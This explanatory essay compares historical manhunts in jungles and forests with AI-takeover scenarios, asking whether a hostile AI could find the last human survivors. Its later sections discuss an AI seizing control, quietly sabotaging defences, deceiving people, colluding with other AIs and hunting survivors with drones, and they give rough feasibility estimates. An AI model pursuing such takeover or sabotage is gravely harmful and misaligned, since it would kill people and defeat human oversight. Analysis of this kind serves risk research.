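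### Jungle gardens in Malaya

The Malayan Emergency was a communist insurgency against British rule that lasted from 1948 to 1960. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 21* (2000) contains accounts of it by former airmen and historians. Malaya was slightly larger than England, and jungle covered about 110,000 km² of it. The insurgents numbered about 8,000 at their peak in 1951. The government had 26 infantry battalions, 67,000 police and almost 300,000 Home Guards.

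The Royal Air Force photographed most of the country many times, in enough detail for crews to pick out individual trees. A former flying-boat captain recalls that the canopy still usually hid the ground and any sign of the insurgents. The typical target was a rectangle of forest about 1,800 m by 900 m, which the crew of one aircraft could bomb and machine-gun for three hours without seeing anyone. Air attacks on camps had some early successes, including 37 insurgents killed in one series of strikes in April 1949, but such successes became rare as the insurgents got better at hiding.

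The insurgents in Malaya had relied on food from Chinese farmers living along the jungle's edge. From 1950 the government moved almost half a million of these people into fenced villages. Sunderland (1964), in *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya*, describes how the government strictly controlled food to keep supplies from reaching the guerrillas. According to Hickey (1971), in *Counterinsurgency Operations in Malaya, 1948-60*, the guerrillas had to split into small, scattered units that lived on what they could grow in the jungle or smuggle out of the villages.

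People who grew food in the forest had to clear trees, and pilots could see the gaps. In February 1956 the crew of an Auster, a light observation plane, spotted a clearing the size of a tennis court near the Thai border, with one or two sheets spread out in it. Officers presumed that insurgents were threshing grain there. Four jets attacked the next day and eight more two days later, though nobody could tell whether the first strike had achieved anything.

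The air force also bombed gardens and sprayed crops from helicopters. But crews found it very difficult to tell the insurgents' plots from those of the Indigenous people who lived in the forest, and the spraying largely stopped. Someone looking for any inhabitants would not have this difficulty, because they would count both kinds of plot.

Soldiers on the ground made most of the contacts. On average, it took 1,800 man-hours of patrolling to meet insurgents once, but only 300 man-hours of waiting in ambush. A rough calculation suggests that the patrols still did far better than chance, probably because they had tracks to follow, information from villagers and prisoners, and some idea of where the insurgents got their food. Ten men walking together at 0.5 km an hour, and noticing any group within 10 m on either side, would search 1.8 km² in 180 hours, or 1,800 man-hours. If the 8,000 insurgents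 lived in groups of ten spread evenly through the jungle, there would be only one group for every 140 km², so it would take about 75 such patrols to produce one expected contact.

Hickey judges food denial the most effective type of operation against the guerrillas in Malaya. He adds that the guerrillas lacked radios and relied on messengers, whose captured letters were a valuable source of intelligence. Stubbs, in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, describes a "new orthodoxy" among historians that credits the government's victory mainly to resettlement, and compares it with other interpretations. When the Emergency ended in 1960, 250 to 500 insurgents were still in the forest near the Thai border.

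A year later, in November 1961, an Auster with two men on board disappeared in an accident near the same border. According to 656 Squadron's *Malaya*, aircraft from four air forces and the squadron itself joined troops and police in a seven-week search but found no trace of it. The aircraft was not found until 1967, even though it was larger than a person, stationary and not deliberately hidden.

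### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the Vietnam War, the United States put sensors on the ground to try to detect movement under the trees. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and jungle paths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) describes how trucks, bicycles and porters carried the supplies in small loads.

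In the Igloo White programme, aircraft dropped 20,000 sensors along the trail, according to Correll's *Igloo White*. The Air Force report *Igloo White* (1971) describes microphones designed to hang in the upper canopy and other sensors that stuck in the ground and registered vibration. Vietnam War Commemoration (2019), a US government programme, describes an area of 100 by 40 km where the sensors were used to detect vehicles and another of 100 by 20 km where they were used to detect people. That is about three sensors per square kilometre over the life of the programme, and fewer at any one time because their batteries ran down. A centre in Thailand collected the signals, predicted traffic and proposed targets every day.

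An Air Force analyst boasted in 1971 that the Americans had wired the trail "like a drugstore pinball machine". In a report on the year to June 1971, Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history programme, called the system the prime source for estimates of enemy supply movements through southern Laos, so the Air Force had little independent data to check those estimates against.

The US Air Force's claims about destroyed trucks were much less credible. A 1971 US Senate staff report noted that the Air Force had claimed to have destroyed more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Much of this exaggeration probably came from judging the results of night attacks from the air, so it isn't evidence that the sensors failed to detect trucks. The Air Force's *Interdiction in Southern Laos, 1960-1968* lists weather, terrain and restrictive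 rules of engagement among the limits on air operations. North Vietnam still supplied major offensives in the south in 1972 and 1975.

American helicopters also carried "people sniffers", which sampled air at treetop height for traces of people, such as ammonia from sweat and urine. Opinions of them differed. One operator told a reporter his unit found something on almost every flight, according to Lighthorse Air Cav's *'People Sniffer' Flushes Enemy* (1967). Kirby, in Army Chemical Review, ranks the device second only to visual sighting for reliably detecting enemy troops. A helicopter pilot quoted in Centaurs in Vietnam's *People Sniffer* called the missions one of the biggest wastes of rockets, ammunition and fuel his unit ever flew.

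The same veterans' website quotes an account of controlled tests in 1967, in which the device responded randomly to ammonia. Kirby reports great success in detecting smoke, including smoke from cooking fires, so the sniffer may have worked mainly as a smoke detector. A smoke detector would have given many false alarms in a country at war. Finding something on every flight is also weak evidence of accuracy, because crews could seldom land to check. According to Laemlein, a military historian, the Viet Cong eventually learned to fool the sniffer.

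### Onoda, Rudolph and the Lykovs

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went on fighting the Second World War on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. The island covers less than 200 km² and had a Philippine Air Force radar station. Onoda began with three companions and lived on wild fruit, stolen rice and villagers' cattle. One companion surrendered in 1950 and another died in a gunfight in 1954. Police shot the last, Kinshichi Kozuka, in October 1972, according to Aflo Images' *Former Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda Returns to Japan*.

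Japan had already declared Onoda legally dead, but Kozuka's death suggested that Onoda was still alive. Damn Interesting, a history website, reports that he evaded every search party that followed. The World War II Multimedia Database's *Hiroo Onoda Surrenders to Filipino Authorities* describes expensive government searches in which aircraft dropped messages from his family.

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old traveller, succeeded in meeting Onoda by camping on Lubang for four days under a Japanese flag. Onoda had been watching him build a fire when they met on 20 February 1974 (Dash 2015, *Final straggler*). The meeting depended on Onoda's willingness to come out, and he still refused to surrender until his former commander came to the island in March and ordered him to.

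Dash's article describes Teruo Nakamura, a soldier who held out even longer, on the Indonesian island of Morotai. A pilot noticed his hut by accident in 1974, and Indonesian troops captured him that December. Aerial observation contributed more to his discovery than to that of any other holdout described here.

Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and later other targets, fled in early 1998 into the mountains of North Carolina, where he had grown up. More than 200 federal agents searched 500,000 acres (about 2,000 km²) with infrared cameras on helicopters, listening posts and hidden cameras, according to Time's *How Luck Ran Out for a Most Wanted Fugitive*. Carolina Public Press' *Ten years later, recalling the arrest of Eric Rudolph* (2013) puts the cost of the hunt at $24 million. In 2000 the government cut the search team to a handful of agents.

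On 31 May 2003, a rookie police officer on night patrol arrested Rudolph as he looked for food behind a grocery shop in Murphy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Eric Rudolph hiding in plain sight* reports that he had moved between two camps within sight of the town's church steeples, although many police officers thought he had left the area. He fished and apparently raided gardens, and some residents said they had seen him without recognising him. A federal official told the Reuters reporter Elgood that Rudolph had lasted so long because he had no contact with anybody.

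The Lykovs, a family of Russian religious dissenters, fled into the forest in 1936 to hide from the Soviet state, and two of the four children were born there. There is no record that anyone was looking for them. All That's Interesting's *Meet The Lykov Family That Survived Alone In The Siberian Wilderness* (2018) reports that the authorities had no record of anyone living in the district.

In 1978 a helicopter pilot was looking for somewhere to land a party of geologists, more than 150 miles (240 km) from the nearest known settlement. Smithsonian Magazine's *For 40 Years, This Russian Family Was Cut Off* describes how he noticed a clearing on a mountainside with long, dark furrows and made several passes before concluding it was a garden. The geologists walked in and found a hut so covered in bark, poles and planks that they might not have recognised it as a dwelling without its tiny window,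 according to Everything Everywhere's *The Lykov Family*. The Lykov family chose to stay, and one daughter, Agafia, still lives there.

Dash (2013) notes in *Lost in the taiga* that prospectors and surveyors had flown over even the most distant parts of Siberia for years. Those flights are poor evidence that the garden was hard to see, because most crews were on their way somewhere else, while this pilot was examining the slopes for gaps in the trees.

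### The search for Joseph Kony

Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that kidnapped children and forced them to fight. By the time the United States joined the hunt on a large scale, his followers were moving through the forests of several Central African countries, across an area journalists often compared to California. President Obama authorised 100 combat-equipped soldiers to help African forces in 2011, according to ARSOF History's *A Team Approach*. The African Gourmet's blog post *U.S. Special Forces Deployed to Uganda* (2023) reports that senators added $50 million for surveillance in 2012 and that military aircraft followed in 2014. A Washington Post analysis in the South China Morning Post, *Why the US and Uganda were willing to give up the hunt*, puts total American spending since 2008 at more than $780 million.

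The operation ended in 2017 with Kony still in hiding. U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. forces transition counter-LRA mission to broader security and stability activities* counts it as a success, because African forces had captured four of the group's five main leaders and fewer than 100 fighters remained, down from a peak of nearly 2,000. Much of that decline came before the Americans deployed, since ARSOF History puts the group's strength at only several hundred in October 2011. The command's general called Kony "irrelevant", according to WGBH's *U.S., Uganda Call Off Search for Infamous Warlord Joseph Kony* (2017).

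The Army's historians attribute much of the group's decline to messages that encouraged fighters to desert, and say that military force alone had failed. In one example from *Hunt for Kony* (2017), the group abducted Peter Kidega Okello at 19, and he decided to escape after reading a leaflet.

Kony's escape is weaker evidence about sensors than one might expect from the money spent on the search. Advocacy groups reported in 2013 that he had sheltered in Kafia Kingi, an enclave under Sudanese control that the African forces could not enter, so searchers may have known roughly where he was without being able to reach him. The published accounts also don't give the flying hours or the area searched, so nobody outside the operation can estimate how likely the aircraft were to find him.

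### Forest camps in Colombia

Colombia had more success with surveillance against the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army with camps in the rainforest. Small Wars Journal's *AvFID* explains that before the United States supplied helicopters, troops took days or weeks to reach the guerrillas on foot or by boat, and mostly stayed in their garrisons. Helicopters let them reach a location found by surveillance before the guerrillas had left.

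An article that Rise Up Times republished describes a covert CIA programme that helped to find FARC camps. Analysts studied satellite images of the jungle, intercepted radio and telephone calls, followed tracking devices and used tips from informants. In November 2010 an air strike killed 13 FARC members, and the defence ministry credited "intensive intelligence work" by the police, according to DefenceTalk. Overhead images helped to locate camps, but public accounts do not show how much they contributed compared with the other sources.

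The FARC also kept some camps hidden. In February 2003 it captured three American contractors whose surveillance plane had crashed in the jungle, and it held them for more than five years despite a major American effort to locate them. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers tricked the guards into handing over the contractors.

### How the cases compare

The table gives rough figures, and the areas are those that people could have been hiding in or that searchers covered.

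| Case | Area | Searchers' effort | People hiding | Food | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya | 110,000 km² of jungle | Up to 26 battalions, plus police and Home Guards | Up to 8,000 | Villagers, then gardens | Gardens, captured messages, ambushes |
| Ho Chi Minh Trail | 6,000 km² | 20,000 sensors | Thousands | Army supplies | Engine noise, vibration, smoke |
| Onoda | Under 200 km² | Repeated search parties and leaflet drops | 4, later 1 | Wild and stolen food | Raids and gunfights, then his own choice |
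| Rudolph | 2,000 km² | Over 200 agents, $24 million | 1 | Fishing, stolen food, rubbish bins | A chance patrol |
| Lykovs | Not searched | None | 6, later 5 | Garden | A chance sighting of the garden |
| Kony | About 400,000 km² | 100 American soldiers and African troops, over $780 million | Under 100 by 2017 | Looting | Not caught |
| FARC | Forests across Colombia | National army and air force, with American aid | Thousands | Bought and farmed | Intercepted calls, informants, tracking devices, images |

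People in four of these cases revealed themselves by growing food or leaving cover to get it. The amount of searching did not reliably predict whether people were found. Onoda held out on a small island despite repeated searches, while the Lykovs were discovered in an enormous forest that nobody had searched. People could avoid capture or contact for decades even when outsiders knew they were in a particular place, as Onoda and the man of Tanaru did.

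### What has changed since

Gardens are much easier to find now than they were in the 1950s, because satellites image the whole forest instead of the strip below an aircraft. Very small ones might still not show up in coarser images. A tennis court covers about 260 m², so the Malayan clearing would fill about 29 pixels in one of Planet's 3 m images, fewer than three in a Sentinel-2 image and less than a third of a Landsat pixel. Walker and Hamilton's search for Amazonian villages excluded clearings up to 19 times as large. A family that lived from its garden all year would need far more land than that, so the Lykovs would probably be easier to find today than an insurgent unit with several small plots.

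For finding someone without a garden, like Rudolph, the relevant advance is combining many thermal images to see through leaves, which the helicopters of 1998 could not do. At the rate estimated earlier, a thousand drones flying only around dawn could cover Rudolph's 2,000 km² in about ten days, if the method works as well in those mountains as it did in Austria. Radar that penetrates foliage would have been more useful on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, since its best results are for vehicles.

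Electronic surveillance has also improved, but it works only on people who use electronic devices. The FARC needed radios and telephones to command an army across a whole country. Onoda and the Lykovs transmitted nothing, and Rudolph avoided all contact. The Malayan insurgents had no radios, but their reliance on messengers made them vulnerable in another way.

Informants, deserters and captured messengers produced many of the successes in these campaigns, and better cameras do not replace them. But modern sensors can make even a little of this information more useful. If a tip narrows a search from a province to a valley, it becomes practical to examine every square metre with drones, which the British in Malaya could not do.

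### Famous evaders are a selected sample

People remember Onoda because he lasted so long. Many Japanese soldiers held out in 1945, and most gave up or died long before 1974. Suppose 1,000 soldiers hide after a war, and each year every remaining one has a 20% chance of being caught, surrendering or dying. After 29 years, one or two would still be hiding. Newspapers would report that they had outwitted searchers for three decades, although about 90% of the original group would have given up, died or been caught within ten years.

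The best-documented manhunts are also a biased sample. Governments spend $24 million on a fugitive only if cheaper methods have failed, so the targets were mostly people who were unusually hard to find. Rudolph, unlike most fugitives, had grown up in the region and knew the mountains.

The same records also omit anyone who hid without others ever learning of them, so they don't establish an upper limit on how long people can stay hidden. The Lykovs would have been missing from them if the geologists' pilot had chosen another valley. When the geologists found the family in 1978, the mother had been dead for 17 years, and three of the four children died in 1981.

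## Scenarios in which an AI searches for survivors

The governments that hunted Rudolph and Kony had limited money and patience. Some writers imagine an AI with far more machines than any government and only a few people left to find. They disagree about whether it could find them all and whether it would try.

### The drones in AI 2027

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, an AI called Consensus-1 attacks humanity in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. The few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, are then "mopped up by drones". The scenario doesn't specify how many people survive, how long the search takes or how the drones find them.

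*AI 2027* explains where the drones come from. By the end of 2028, AI-managed factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the United States and China both have swarms of insect-sized drones, and in 2030 factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps for about three months before the attack. So Consensus-1 already has machines in some of the remote places where people might survive.

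The Austrian forest trials give a rough idea of what such an industry could do. Suppose one month's output consisted entirely of drones like those in the trials, each covering about 0.11 km² an hour. The world has about 40 million km² of forest, so one pass would take roughly 370 million flying hours. A million drones flying for two hours around each dawn would need about six months. At the trials' very uncertain rate of false alerts, they would also have to check about 700 million false alerts. Nobody has shown that the method works in rainforest. The search would be slow but feasible for the industry the scenario assumes, so the scenario's plausibility depends mainly on whether that industry could exist by 2030.

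The calculation leaves out the scenario's examples, people in submarines and bunkers, because a thermal camera can't detect them through several metres of seawater or earth. But both groups eventually run out of food or other supplies.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare forecasting the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose specific events to make themselves think concretely, and say they are not particularly attached to this scenario.

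### Dispersal as protection

Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that AI could not kill everyone. To test it, they assumed an AI was trying to do so and asked only whether it could succeed.

The hypothesis held up for nuclear war. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that people are too numerous and dispersed for the world's warheads to hit them all. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but Vermeer considers pandemics a plausible extinction threat. RAND's report is more cautious in the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

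Vermeer's report describes the "follow-up actions to reach isolated groups" that an attacker would then need, but does not estimate how hard these groups would be to find.

On RAND's numbers, a search would have to find 99.4% of the survivors to reduce them from 800,000 to below 5,000. If every survivor were equally detectable, a random search would need a coverage of about 5, equivalent to sweeping the whole area five times. But if 1% were in places that no sensor ever observed, 8,000 would remain however often the search was repeated.

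An AI could cause human extinction without finding every survivor. Eight thousand people in scattered bands might not be enough for the species to recover, since the bands would have to find one another. RAND's report also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

Forecasters have also argued that people are too dispersed to wipe out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics), debated and estimated the chances of various disasters. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports one argument that extinction is unlikely, which is that millions of people live very remotely and an AI would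 have little incentive to make the large effort needed to kill them.

This argument combines a claim about difficulty with a claim about motive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that both groups thought a catastrophe would lead to extinction roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The dispersal argument was one of several reasons for the gap between the two rows.

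The superforecasters partly doubted that powerful AI would arrive at all. In a later survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour, or something comparably transformative, would exist by 2070. Since 1% is still low, they also doubted that such an AI would kill everyone.

The forecasts date from October 2022, and AI has advanced greatly since then. Estimates of the danger still vary widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20% but calls such numbers wild guesses. The tournament's arguments are therefore more useful than its percentages.

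### Time and resistance

Existential risk researchers replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because an AI could take control without killing everyone and then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. On this view, the difficulty of reaching the last survivors would only delay extinction.

A slow search would probably give survivors little protection if the AI stayed in control and kept looking. Six months is a long time for a rescue team to spend surveying the world's forests, but not for an AI that expects to rule for centuries.

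Survivors could also become easier to find over time. If 5,000 people in farming communities grew by 3% a year, about the rate of Amazonian peoples after contact, there would be nearly 100,000 of them a century later. Based on the cleared land per person measured in Amazonian villages, they would need about 100 to 1,400 km² of clearings. Satellites could easily find that much cleared land in a forest, so a searcher might only have to wait for the population to recover.

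In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes an earlier step in the scenario. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for most diseases. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install protective equipment in buildings. He does not argue that remote people would stay hidden.

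He concludes that an attack would probably fail in part, and that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI already in a powerful position. His biological defences would not stop the scenario's tiny drones, but he thinks it is easier to see how people could defend against the drones.

For his defences to work, local authorities would have to run physical security, including protection against drones, independently of the leading AI. That AI would also have to be unable either to disable every defence at once or to persuade people not to defend themselves. Then there would be far more survivors than *AI 2027* describes. Many would be in cities whose locations everyone knows, so hiding would hardly protect them and their safety would depend on resisting drones.

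In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo concedes part of this, writing that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly for length. But he thinks the defences would fail if every superintelligent AI were hostile, because those AIs would design them and could quietly sabotage them. He also suspects that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose.

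Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month delay would matter little because building physical infrastructure takes years. Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile AIs could cooperate against people, so competition would help only if at least one AI were on humanity's side. A single company may also not dominate. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader.

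### What the claim assumes

Someone who argues that remoteness would offer no concealment from an AI relies on some or all of the five premises below.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Maps already record every settlement | Accuracy tests of building maps, settlements found in polio campaigns | Láng-Ritter's team found many rural people missing from population maps, but Koebe and colleagues think most are merely in the wrong place |
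| The record is current | Dates of the images, satellite capacity, cloud statistics | Satellite companies promise near-continuous monitoring, but Glazer and colleagues struggled to detect abandoned buildings |
| Searchers can find people again after they move | Monitoring of uncontacted peoples and herders | Walker, Flinn and colleagues doubt it for nomadic hunter-gatherers |
| Searchers can repeat the search without limit | Search theory, forest trials, historical manhunts | RAND's critics expect unlimited time, but Buterin expects resistance |
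| Satellites, drones, power and data links keep working | Analysis of what machines need from people, with no direct test | RAND's team doubts it for AI that depends on today's infrastructure, but *AI 2027* assumes it |

Not all five are needed for the claim to be true. A searcher who can cover the whole Earth repeatedly doesn't need a starting map, and an old map is still useful to one who can't. Even if a village on the map has been abandoned, the searcher knows where people were living a few years ago, just as Brazil's field teams know the territories of uncontacted groups. But a searcher with a perfect map of today's villages would still have to find anyone who fled from them.

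A catastrophe would probably make people move. Most of the evidence about settlements comes from places where families had no reason to leave suddenly. Borno is a partial exception, but the analysts there could not reliably tell where displaced families had gone. The successes of settlement mapping are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find people who have just fled.

Repeated searches would probably expose most people who light fires, grow food or cross open ground, but not someone who stays underground. Past cases of people evading searchers for a long time are only modest evidence that someone could evade a search that never stops, because many of those searches lapsed or shrank, as the one for Rudolph did.

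There is no direct evidence that the machines would keep working, because everything known about finding remote people comes from a world where staff maintain power stations and ground antennas. RAND's report concludes that after a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The report lists four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction: the ability to operate without human maintainers, an intention to cause extinction, control over key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

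Satellites run on solar power, so they would not all fail at once. However, they need antennas on the ground to send them instructions and receive their images, and drag eventually brings down those in low orbits. A searcher with one working data centre that held old images could still know where villages stood before the catastrophe, even if it could not photograph them again.

*AI 2027* avoids the problem by having robots build and maintain the factories before the attack. An AI that attacked before it had such an industry would lose much of its ability to search. The research group AI Impacts has published a post on how long an AI would depend on a world that people can live in. One commenter accepted that this period was longer than zero days but complained that the post did not consider how a capable AI would try to shorten it. Neither the post nor the comment gives a reliable estimate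 of the period's length.

### An AI that seeks everyone and one that doesn't

How much detection matters depends on why an AI would be searching. It would be decisive for an AI determined to kill everyone, because a single overlooked group could defeat that aim if it were large enough to recover.

*But why would the AI kill us?* gives one reason for such thoroughness, arguing that removing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. This worry is plausible for engineers with access to advanced computers, but much less convincing for a few dozen hunter-gatherers, who could not build a computer for many generations, if ever.

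An AI that cared only about future rivals could leave remote groups alone and watch for signs that they were rebuilding. Large fields, roads, furnaces and electric lights are far easier to detect than people, so it would need much less capable sensors than the drones in *AI 2027* would. The groups might then survive for as long as they stayed small.

The forecasters' point about incentives suggests that an AI might not care about remote groups. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, by the volunteer-supported website AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might not go out of its way to target them. It argues that they would probably die anyway from the side effects of the AI's growth, because an industry expanding without limit could cover the land, overheat it or use up its materials. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things are a source of energy, so a forest could be worth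 burning even if the AI didn't care about anyone living there.

If this happened, hiding would give no protection, since even a family that no drone had ever detected would lose its forest. It would not protect people from the third threat that RAND examined either, which was deliberate and extreme heating of the planet. The team considered this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute to it. However, the expansion argument depends on two assumptions, that the AI has no concern for people at all and that industry keeps growing, and critics dispute the first.

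In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if hostile AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone would die within 300 years. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion, about 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people, and roughly another 4 from killing during or after the takeover to gain or keep power. On these figures, detection could be decisive only in the last two causes, which account for about a third of the cases that end in extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so this proportion is at best a rough guide.

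Greenblatt's estimate of the danger from expansion is low mainly because he thinks sparing people would probably delay an AI's growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even very slight concern for people might therefore be enough for an AI to spare them, and he considers such concern about 85% likely. One commenter put the likelihood at no more than 10% to 15%, doubting that training that failed to make an AI safe would still make it care about people. If the commenter is right, expansion would be much more dangerous than Greenblatt estimates.

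Greenblatt mentions the possibility that an AI with that slight concern might wreck the environment but keep people alive in shelters. To shelter them, it would have to know where they were. A remote family that was impossible to find would then be in danger, because the AI could destroy their surroundings without realising that anyone lived there.
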